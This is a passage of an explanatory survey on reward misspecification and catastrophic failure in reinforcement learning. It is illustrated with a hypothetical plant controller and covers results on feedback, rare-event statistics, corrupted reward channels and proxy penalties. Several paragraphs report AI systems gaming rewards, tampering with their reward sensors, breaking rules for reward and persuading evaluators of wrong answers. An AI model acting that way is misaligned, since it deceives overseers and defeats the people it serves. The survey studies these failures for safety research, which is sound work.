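The theorem works for any threshold between the two reference points, so it doesn't settle how bad performance must be to count as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, published in November, propose a scale. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

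$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset} .$$

The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Falling below it means that the agent has done harm, but the harm could be as minor as knocking over a vase. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ sets the scale for the harm. It is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, the probability distribution over these events is independent of the true reward and is the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

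Marklund and colleagues explain this with the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A program whose essential part is 12 symbols long can randomly fill a world of a billion cells with 440 types of block. A random filling almost certainly contains no city, so it is a catastrophe compared with a world where a player has built one. A program that short can't describe the player's ideal city or a city of giant spiders that the player would detest. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case, which only a malicious agent would aim for. This argument is informal, and someone could contrive a programming language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

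A gridworld of 48 by 48 cells, with edges that wrap around, is small enough for exact calculation. One randomly chosen cell is the best place to be and another is the worst. The reward is close to 1 near the best cell, close to −1 near the worst and close to 0 far from both. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total.

The orthogonal value is 0. The best and worst cells are equally likely to be anywhere, so any cell chosen without knowing where they are has an average reward of zero.

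The baseline is higher because people have already been at work. The starting cell tends to be near the best one, and staying there forever would be worth about 4.1. Without an agent, the state also moves one cell closer to the best cell in 80% of steps, which adds about 3.7. The baseline value is therefore about 7.8, and the threshold for $\eta = 0.5$ is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 7.8 = 3.9 .$$

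An agent that froze the world in its starting state would score 4.1, just above this threshold. On this scale, stopping all human progress is nearly as bad as undoing half of the total value.

The definition also applies to the plant's two settings. Suppose the value is the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, and operators would use A if there were no controller. The baseline is then 0.999. The orthogonal value is about 0, because a random arrangement of pipes and valves is not a working plant. A controller that always chooses B has a value of 0.37, so it is 0.63-catastrophic. Over 100 rounds, the same controller would be only 0.095-catastrophic.

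These values are averages over everything the designer is unsure of before building the agent. A design with a 1% chance of losing everything and otherwise no effect is therefore only 0.01-catastrophic. A regulator who cares about rare disasters would have to set $\eta$ very low. Cross and colleagues instead call a proxy "$\eta$-catastrophic" if optimising it without limit brings human value down to a fixed level $\eta$ or lower.

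Before settling on the orthogonal value, Marklund and colleagues used the value that a maximally competent agent would reach while pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. The primordial value in the March theorem is defined this way. They now consider this definition problematic because it depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. This doesn't affect the theorem's proof, but it means someone has to show, for each real environment, that pursuing an unrelated goal would end badly.

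### Whether trained systems are like this

The March paper claims to cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, arguing that the theorem doesn't depend on where the proxy comes from. Whatever method developers use, they specify the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the reward carries limited information about what people want.

The theorem is about objectives, but as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy acknowledge, deployed systems may not optimise the objectives they were trained on. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the system with frozen parameters, so it isn't explicitly optimising anything. Some researchers worry that such a system may still act as if it were, but the theorem doesn't establish when that happens.

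Experiments on language models give some reason to doubt this scenario. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias. On science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

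Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. This fits the paper's more general argument that very few of the possible systems that act over time are optimisers of a fixed objective, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort.

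The tests used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence about later, more capable ones. They also used tasks where success was well defined, such as passing a program's tests. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the training objective is poor, the error it causes would dominate as capability grows and the other errors shrink, which is the situation the March theorem describes.

Inconsistency wouldn't make a plant controller safe either. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that resemble industrial accidents. Averaging many attempts reduces the variance, but a controller can't make repeated attempts if one of them destroys the plant.

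A different objection is that even if AI systems pursue goals, imperfect goals need not lead to catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises the argument that misaligned agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. An agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. To predict catastrophe, one has to show that the agent cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

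Thorstad grants that a goal could go badly wrong if designers had to write it as a simple formula, such as curing cancer as fast as possible. But language models understand a good deal about morality and what people mean. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o that goal and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad also objects to arguments that count possible goals. Even if most ways of reassigning an agent's values favour avoiding shutdown, we can infer little from this about the values a particular training process instils. Similarly, many possible sets of values favour robbing an old lady, but someone who helps her across the street did not avoid those values merely by luck.

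This objection bears on the assumption of independent rewards, although it was not aimed at the March theorem, which doesn't require an agent to seek power. Under that assumption, a designer can't convey a general concept such as harm and has to supply information about each outcome separately. But a model that has learned the concept from a vast amount of human writing may need only a short instruction to apply it to new cases.

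But a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. GPT-4o was answering a question about a hypothetical goal, and nobody had trained it to maximise the speed of cancer research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them in order to obtain reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Neither example is close to a catastrophe, but both show that a capable system can optimise a proxy even when it has the knowledge to do better, so Thorstad's evidence of moral understanding doesn't rule out this kind of catastrophe.

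### What the theorem means for the plant

The theorem barely constrains a controller that can only choose between A and B. The designers could make it safe with one bit of information by telling it to always choose A. The alarm payoff fails because it ranks the two settings wrongly, not because the right ranking is too long to write down.

Random behaviour isn't safe there either. A controller that chose A or B by a coin toss each round would have a 61% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, better than always choosing B but far worse than always choosing A. Marklund and colleagues note in their November paper that random actions could do great damage in some environments.

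The argument becomes more relevant if the designers also let the controller change alarm thresholds, schedule maintenance and rewrite its own software. It then has many ways to produce quiet rounds, and the designers can't check them all. A more capable controller would find more of them, so an upgrade could make the plant more dangerous even if the payoff stayed the same.

The theorem assumes that the designers specify the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment, so it leaves open whether they could avoid a catastrophe by continuing to revise the objective. The March paper suggests that an agent might receive feedback as it acts, ask the designers about outcomes it is unsure of, or learn from its surroundings what they want. Each of these would reduce how much the designers must specify at the start, but the paper doesn't prove that any of them would prevent a catastrophe.

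## What feedback can reveal about catastrophe

Designers can correct a wrong objective only if they can tell it is wrong. Experience reveals most errors. Suppose the plant's controller overestimates how much product setting B yields. It chooses B, the flow meter shows less product than predicted, and after a few rounds the estimate falls to the right level. An underestimate takes longer to correct, because the controller avoids a setting it wrongly rates as poor, but trying that setting occasionally is enough.

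Errors about catastrophe are harder to correct. As Plaut and colleagues point out, a learner sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. A round without a catastrophe looks the same whether the risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The learner would discover the danger only through the catastrophe itself, which ends the learning.

A learner that has tried B and is still running has seen only evidence that B is safe. B's risk is really 1 in 1,000, but suppose the controller starts out thinking that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely. After 1,000 rounds on B without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 27%. After 3,000 rounds, it is below 5%. The controller has reasoned correctly but moved away from the truth, because the evidence for the higher risk appears only in plants that have exploded.

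### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record proves. If each round carries the same independent risk $p$, the chance of $N$ rounds without a catastrophe is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A risk above $3/N$ would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, so $3/N$ is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

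Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule when keyhole surgery was growing quickly and some surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

At the plant, the rule gives the following limits. The last two columns show how likely each setting is to produce the clean record.

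| Clean rounds | 95% upper limit on the risk | Chance that B gets this far | Chance that A gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 97% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 99.7% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 5% |

Showing that a setting's risk is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million rounds without a catastrophe. At one round per hour, that is 342 years. Even the cautious setting A, whose risk is exactly 1 in a million, would cause a catastrophe in 95% of such tests. To have a 95% chance of passing, a setting would need a risk of about 1 in 58 million.

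A fleet can collect clean rounds much faster than a single plant. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test the injury rate.

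Ten years later, the fleets are large enough for some of these tests. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. Analysts noted that the cars keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

How much a driving record reveals depends on the type of crash. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found statistically significant reductions in crashes that set off an airbag or caused an injury. But a typical driver would have been in only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A fleet no safer than a typical driver would have had none about 30% of the time, so a record of no such crashes in Atlanta alone would prove little about the fleet's risk of them.

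The rule of three also assumes that future rounds will be like past ones. But pipes wear out, and a controller that is still learning changes its policy. Clean rounds under an old policy may be weak evidence about the new one.

$3/N$ is also not a good estimate of the risk itself. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper limit out of caution can backfire when the number is used in a later decision. Suppose operators have run A for 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe and know from long records elsewhere that B fails once in 1,000. A planner who used the upper limit of 3 in 1,000 for A would choose B, even if A were safer. The paper recommends using all available knowledge instead, which here could include an engineer's understanding of why A puts less strain on the pipes. Regulators require the rule in drug safety,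 but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make side effects nobody saw in a trial look more frequent than they are.

### Why the wrong ranking comes first

The controller learns quickly from alarms while the record still contains almost no catastrophes. In 1,000 rounds, A sets off about 10 alarms and B about 1. If alarms and catastrophes are unrelated and both runs finish, A will have more alarms than B 99.8% of the time. The controller therefore needs only about 2,000 rounds to learn that B, the dangerous setting, sets off fewer alarms.

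The controller learns nothing useful about survival from those same rounds. In 37% of cases, B runs for its 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe, so the controller has seen none with either setting. It then has strong evidence that B is quieter but none that B is more dangerous. In the other 63%, it gets that evidence only when a catastrophe destroys the plant.

Rarity is only part of the problem. The real plant also can't be rebuilt after a catastrophe, so engineers can't compare the settings by counting catastrophes under each. If they had a test rig that they could rebuild after every failure, 10,000 rounds on each setting would produce about 10 catastrophes under B and almost certainly none under A. They would still need millions of rounds to establish how safe A is, but they would know which setting to use.

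### Heaven or Hell

Cleverer experiments can't remove this obstacle, as the "Heaven or Hell" problem of Plaut and colleagues shows. One of two actions leads to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the learner can't find out which is which without taking one of them.

Suppose the learner picks the first action with probability $q$. It has no information that differs between the worlds, so it does this in both. Its chance of ending up in Hell is $q$ in one world and $1-q$ in the other, so in at least one of them it is 50% or more. If Heaven pays 1 per round and Hell pays 0, the learner's expected regret in that world is at least

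$$\frac{T}{2},$$

which is not sublinear. No method of reasoning helps, because there is nothing to reason from before the choice and nothing to rescue after it.

The plant is a milder case, since one round on B carries a risk of only 1 in 1,000. If the controller tries B for 10 rounds, the chance of destroying the plant is about 1%. The chance of exposing the danger is the same, because only a catastrophe would expose it. A longer test raises both chances equally.

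A learner could also refuse to try anything unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that can always abstain for a payoff of 0 or commit to an existing policy. The payoff from committing is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining is safe, but the learner doesn't find out what payoff committing would have given. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its payoff can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance from them.

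Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner needs caution in this model. Suppose the payoff for committing falls by $L$ per unit of distance, and distances are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite. Then a learner that always commits in the first round, as standard algorithms do when they try every action once, has infinite expected regret from that round alone.

Caution provably isn't always enough. Suppose every situation lies at distance $T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. In one possible world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In another, it always gives $1 - LT$. A learner that commits even once loses about $LT$ in the bad world, and one that never commits misses a total reward of $T$ in the good world, so its regret in one of the worlds grows in proportion to $T$. A learner can therefore explore safely only if some situations are familiar enough that a mistake would do only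 limited harm.

### Agents that must try everything

Heaven or Hell involves a single choice. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that keep exploring, and proved that agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment end up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof depends on the possibility of Heaven.

Suppose an agent has tried a dangerous course of action nine times and will never try it again. Its experience is equally consistent with the real environment and with a hypothetical one in which a tenth try would bring the maximum payoff forever. The agent would never become optimal in the hypothetical environment, because it would never make the tenth try. An agent that is sure to become optimal in every environment must therefore make the tenth try, and by the same reasoning the eleventh and every one after that.

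If every try has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero. The agent escapes only if it becomes incapacitated first. Cohen and colleagues exclude environments that offer near-maximal payoffs forever, because an agent that had found such payoffs could stop exploring. The three best-known agents of this type explore so persistently that the conclusion holds for them even without this exclusion.

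The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, and it might come long after anyone has stopped using the agent. The theorem also applies only to agents required to be eventually optimal in every computable environment, and designers can drop that requirement. As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, although it bothered him that he might be missing something.

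An agent that simply maximises its expected reward, given its beliefs, can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action in the first round raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try would then have an expected value of at most 0.46, so it stops.

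Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given their theorem about what happens to persistent explorers. But what the agent tries before it stops depends on its initial beliefs. In the example, the agent loses half a point for a failed try. If it initially underestimates a fatal danger, the same calculation can lead it to try something it doesn't survive.

### Near misses

Near misses may be common even though catastrophes are rare. Plaut and colleagues mention in a footnote that a learner may sometimes be able to detect these "close calls", but they doubt it could ever observe the exact probability of catastrophe.

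Suppose engineers fit a pressure gauge to the part of the plant that has no alarm sensor. They find that pressure spikes once in 10 rounds under B and once in 10,000 rounds under A, and that 1 spike in 100 bursts a pipe. The overall risks are the same as before, 1 in 1,000 for B and 1 in a million for A. In 50 rounds, B will produce about five spikes, while A will almost certainly produce none. The risk of disaster during 50 rounds on B is 5%, compared with 63% during 1,000 rounds.

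The substitute works here because every catastrophe begins with a spike and a spike is equally dangerous under both settings. The alarms fail the first condition because B's catastrophes begin where no alarm can detect them. Near misses can also mislead by failing the second condition. If the designers rewarded the controller for avoiding spikes, it might learn to replace many small ones with a few enormous ones, reducing the number of spikes but raising the risk. Counting spikes also doesn't reveal how likely a spike is to burst a pipe. Someone has to find that out separately, for example by testing pipes to destruction in a workshop.

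In Waymo's figures across its cities, both the frequent, mostly minor crashes and the rare serious ones have fallen sharply, so the frequent crashes have been a fair guide to the rare ones. At the Texas City refinery, the number of equipment leaks would have been a better guide to the risk of disaster than the injury rate.

A near miss is also ambiguous, because it shows both that something dangerous happened and that the system survived. Suppose an engineer expects a spike once in 1,000 rounds on B and treats every probability that a spike will burst a pipe as equally plausible. The average of those probabilities is one half, so the estimated risk of a burst is 1 in 2,000 per round. Then 100 rounds bring 10 spikes and no burst. Bayes' rule lowers the estimated chance of a burst from 1 in 2 to 1 in 12 per spike. But spikes now appear to come once in 10 rounds, so the estimated risk per round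 rises to 1 in 120, and the engineer should consider the setting more dangerous than before even though no pipe burst.

In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people tended to read near misses as successes rather than warnings. A controller that learns only from payoffs does this automatically, because a round that nearly ends in an explosion earns the same payoff as an uneventful one.

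### Feedback that is itself corrupted

The feedback discussed so far has been accurate, though sparse or irrelevant. Instruments can also give false readings, as the level gauge at Texas City did. A learner that seeks high readings tends towards states where the instruments read too high.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this problem. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines what reward the agent sees instead.

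They first prove that, without any limit on the corruption, the agent cannot learn what is good. For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which a state worth $r$ is worth $1-r$, and in which the sensors distort the rewards so that the agent sees exactly the same numbers. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Over $t$ rounds, its true rewards in the two worlds satisfy

$$G_{\text{world}} + G_{\text{mirror}} = t .$$

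A robot that observes a high reward in the shower can't tell whether that reward is corrupt, or whether the shower is truly wonderful and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. More generally, two environments can show an agent the same rewards while having opposite true rewards that sum to 1 in each round. An agent that earns 0.9 per round in one then earns 0.1 per round in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

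Some limit on the corruption is therefore necessary, but it may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues consider worlds with only a few corrupt states, plenty of good ones and no traps. In some of these, an agent that maximises the observed reward still does almost as badly as possible. The same is true of an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

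Their main remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state without being in it. Ordinarily the agent sees the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts a false reading there. If it can also ask a person in the kitchen what the shower is worth, it can compare the answers. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false reports. If reports from both states agree that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be correct, since otherwise both states would be giving false reports. An ordinary agent that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only one of the four possible combinations of true values.

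If at most $q$ states give false reports, a majority vote among more than $2q$ states reveals the truth. A report from a single state also reveals it if the designers know that state to be reliable, as with the laboratory. At the plant, a reliable source in the control room could tell the controller about B before the controller tries it. The engineer's answers are feedback of this kind.

Where no such reports are available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, instead of choosing the highest. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the same favourable assumptions hold, its average regret per round is at most about 0.06.

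They tested this in a small grid world with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning algorithm had an average observed reward of 0.92 but an average true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents had average true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77, though individual runs varied widely. With only one good tile, the quantilising agents' average true rewards fell to between 0.05 and 0.38.

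These guarantees don't extend to irreparable harm. The proofs for decoupled feedback and for the simple quantilising agent assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and they have it explore at random first. A plant controller that explored every state at random would cause a catastrophe before it could use what it had learned. The useful idea for a controller that must avoid catastrophe is that reports about a dangerous state can come from a safe one.

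The problem has become more practical since the 2017 paper, which used an agent that hijacks its own reward channel as a hypothetical example. The 2026 survey of reward hacking treats such tampering as an established pattern.

### Disasters that a learner forgets

Even accurate feedback about a catastrophe helps only while the learner remembers it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that deep Q-networks tend to forget the disasters they have learned to avoid. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns to predict the total future reward of each action, usually from a store of recent experiences. Once it has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of that disaster become rarer in its training data. Its predictions for dangerous states then drift until it enters those states again. A huge penalty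 for disaster doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the disasters.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a toy game. A player on a hill can step left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but it dies if it goes over the edge just past the top. The solution is to step left above a certain height and right below it. The network soon learned a good policy, but with further training it ended up always stepping right, and the player kept dying periodically. In the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the network also settled into a constant rate of failure.

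Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. After every catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states before it in a permanent list of dangerous states. The fear model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so the dangerous ones never become rare in its data. The learner then maximises

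$$r - \lambda F(s),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $F(s)$ is the predicted probability of catastrophe from the next state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear.

The fear penalty is another proxy, so it could also distort the goal. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the damage when the fear model is accurate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, the learner loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ of average reward. They used $\lambda = 40$ in the hill game, so a best policy that spent 1% of its time in danger would allow a loss of up to 0.4. The guarantee is useful mainly when the best policy rarely enters dangerous states.

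In the hill game, every learner with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In the pole-balancing task, the result depended on how early the warning came. A warning in only the last five moves before a fall came too late for the learner to recover, so Lipton and colleagues used a range of 20 moves. They also tried training the original network more often on its past catastrophes, but this did not help.

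They then tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In *Asteroids*, fear brought higher scores and fewer deaths. In *Freeway*, the ordinary network never scored within the time allowed, but the fearful one learned quickly. In *Seaquest*, scores rose but deaths occurred about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the learner may have learned to trade lives for points, which a finite penalty always permits if the reward is large enough.

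*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also generates fear inside the agent. It draws on the biology of fear, in which animals use memories of earlier encounters to judge new threats.

The fear model of Lipton and colleagues can learn only from catastrophes that have already happened. A game can supply thousands of them without real harm, and a fleet that loses one vehicle can use the record to protect the others. A new plant with a single controller has no such record, so the controller's list of dangerous states stays empty until the first explosion.

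## What a learner can do without outside help

A new plant has no record of explosions for its controller to learn from, so its designers can only try to limit the damage from a wrong payoff. They can stop training early, keep the controller close to a policy they trust, discount doubtful payoffs, forbid certain actions or let the controller decline to act. None of these measures gives the controller more information about the goal while it runs.

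### Stopping before the proxy does harm

If more optimisation eventually makes a policy worse, one remedy is to stop optimising before that point. Karwowski and colleagues found that optimising a proxy first helped and then did harm in 19.3% of their 30,400 tests. They explain this pattern geometrically and use the explanation to derive a rule for when to stop.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later rounds given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected payoff is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so every payoff function has one direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true payoff's direction measures how much the two disagree.

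Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If the policy starts inside the solid and the angle is below 90°, this also raises the true payoff. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true payoff.

The same thing can happen on a flat map. Suppose the proxy rises fastest to the north and the true payoff rises fastest 40° west of north. Each step north gains 1 unit of proxy and 0.77 units of true payoff. Then the path meets a wall that runs 70° east of north. Each step along the wall still gains 0.34 units of proxy but loses 0.34 units of true payoff.

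The designers don't know the true direction, but they may know that the angle is at most some $\theta$. The rule is to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy payoff}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R\|,$$

where $\|R\|$ is the fastest rate at which the proxy can rise. On the map, $\|R\|$ is 1 and $\sin 40°$ is 0.64, so training stops at the wall. If the true payoff had instead risen fastest 40° *east* of north, each further step would have gained 0.87 units of it. The rule stops anyway, because it guards against every direction within 40° of the proxy's.

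In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding the drop is essential.

The guarantee fails if the designers underestimate the angle, and in the worst case the policy does as badly as it would have without early stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the data used to learn the reward, or from an expensive source such as expert judgement.

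Early stopping can't help at the chemical plant. With only two settings, the solid is just a line between "always A" and "always B", so two payoffs point either the same way along it or in opposite directions. The alarm payoff points towards B and the survival chance points towards A, so the angle between them is 180° and any training makes the controller more dangerous.

### Staying near a trusted policy

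Another approach is to let the learner improve on a policy that people already trust without straying far from it. *Correlated Proxies* observes that designers choose a proxy because it seems to work for some familiar range of behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speeds usually go with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally.

In the paper, a proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that a base policy $\pi_0$ visits.

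To measure how far a new policy $\pi$ has strayed, the paper uses the chi-squared divergence

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_0}(s,a)}\right] - 1,$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$. Let $p$ be the rise in average proxy reward from $\pi_0$ to $\pi$, counted in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. If $\pi$ never does anything that $\pi_0$ never does, the rise in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

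$$\frac{1}{r}\left(p - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right).$$

A learner that maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{D}$ therefore raises a lower bound on its true improvement. If that bound rises above zero, the learner has not hacked the reward in the paper's sense.

The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare actions than the KL divergence that language model developers normally use. If the base policy shuts the plant's relief line once in a million rounds and the new policy does so once in a thousand, the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, but the chi-squared divergence $D$ is about 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the penalty blocks this change unless it raises the average proxy reward by more than 0.44 standard deviations.

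The paper also compares policies by the situations they reach, as well as the actions they choose. One of its experiments simulates a patient with diabetes, and the proxy rewards a low cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, so each choice looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Such a policy incurs little penalty for its actions but a clear one for the situations it visits. The paper proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

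The experiments compared these penalties in several simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
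| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every task. In the glucose task, the penalty on situations and actions recovered most of what training on the true reward could achieve. In the pandemic task it recovered only about a tenth, because a policy that has to stay near a mediocre one can't become much better. In a fifth task, a language model answered prompts, and penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions. There the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81, from a base of 16.37).

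These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that designers who don't know the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues also extend the method. Instead of trusting one proxy, they consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with it under the trusted policy, and train the learner to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This worst case has an exact formula. With the same $p$ and $D$, the rise in true reward is at least

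$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - p^2}.$$

For $r = 0.9$, $D = 1$ and $p = 0.8$, this guarantees a gain of 0.46 standard deviations, whereas the earlier formula guarantees 0.40. Setting each formula to zero shows that both become positive when $p$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}$. The newer method can therefore guarantee a larger improvement and may choose a different policy, but it doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements.

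In tests on the same five tasks, the new method had better worst-case rewards than the old one, partly because it estimated $D$ more accurately. Both methods estimate $D$ with a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The old method trained this network too little, and its policies still visited places where the trusted policy had never been. Training the network more reduced these visits.

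The guarantee doesn't cover such places, because the correlation doesn't limit the reward there. When a policy went there during testing, Liu and colleagues left that run out of its worst-case score and reported separately how often this happened. A policy can therefore have a good worst-case score and still occasionally go to places the guarantee doesn't cover.

The method also needs a value for $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. For each task, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. It shows designers which features a policy is most likely to sacrifice, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included other features.

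Suppose the plant's operators ran most rounds on A and the rest on B. Each switch to B raised the chance of a quiet round and lowered the chance of survival, so the correlation is −1 and neither guarantee applies. The controller couldn't detect this from records without catastrophes, because every round in them ended equally well and a correlation can't be calculated when one of the quantities never varies. If the operators had only ever used A, the penalty for choosing B would be infinite, so the controller would stay with A and would be safe because the operators had been right about A.

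### Discounting rewards the learner is unsure of

A learner may have no trusted policy to stay near, but it may still be able to tell which rewards are doubtful. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives the learner five separate estimates of each action's value and three simulated human annotators who score the rewards. Disagreement within either group counts as uncertainty. If $v$ is the average estimate and $u$ the combined uncertainty, the learner ranks actions by

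$$\frac{v}{1 + \lambda u},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is.

In the main test, an agent crossed a grid of 100 squares towards a goal worth 10 points. Three trap squares gave the agent 4 points per visit, although the designers wanted it to avoid them. Over the last 100 attempts, a standard learner visited traps about 4,290 times and the cautious learner 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%.

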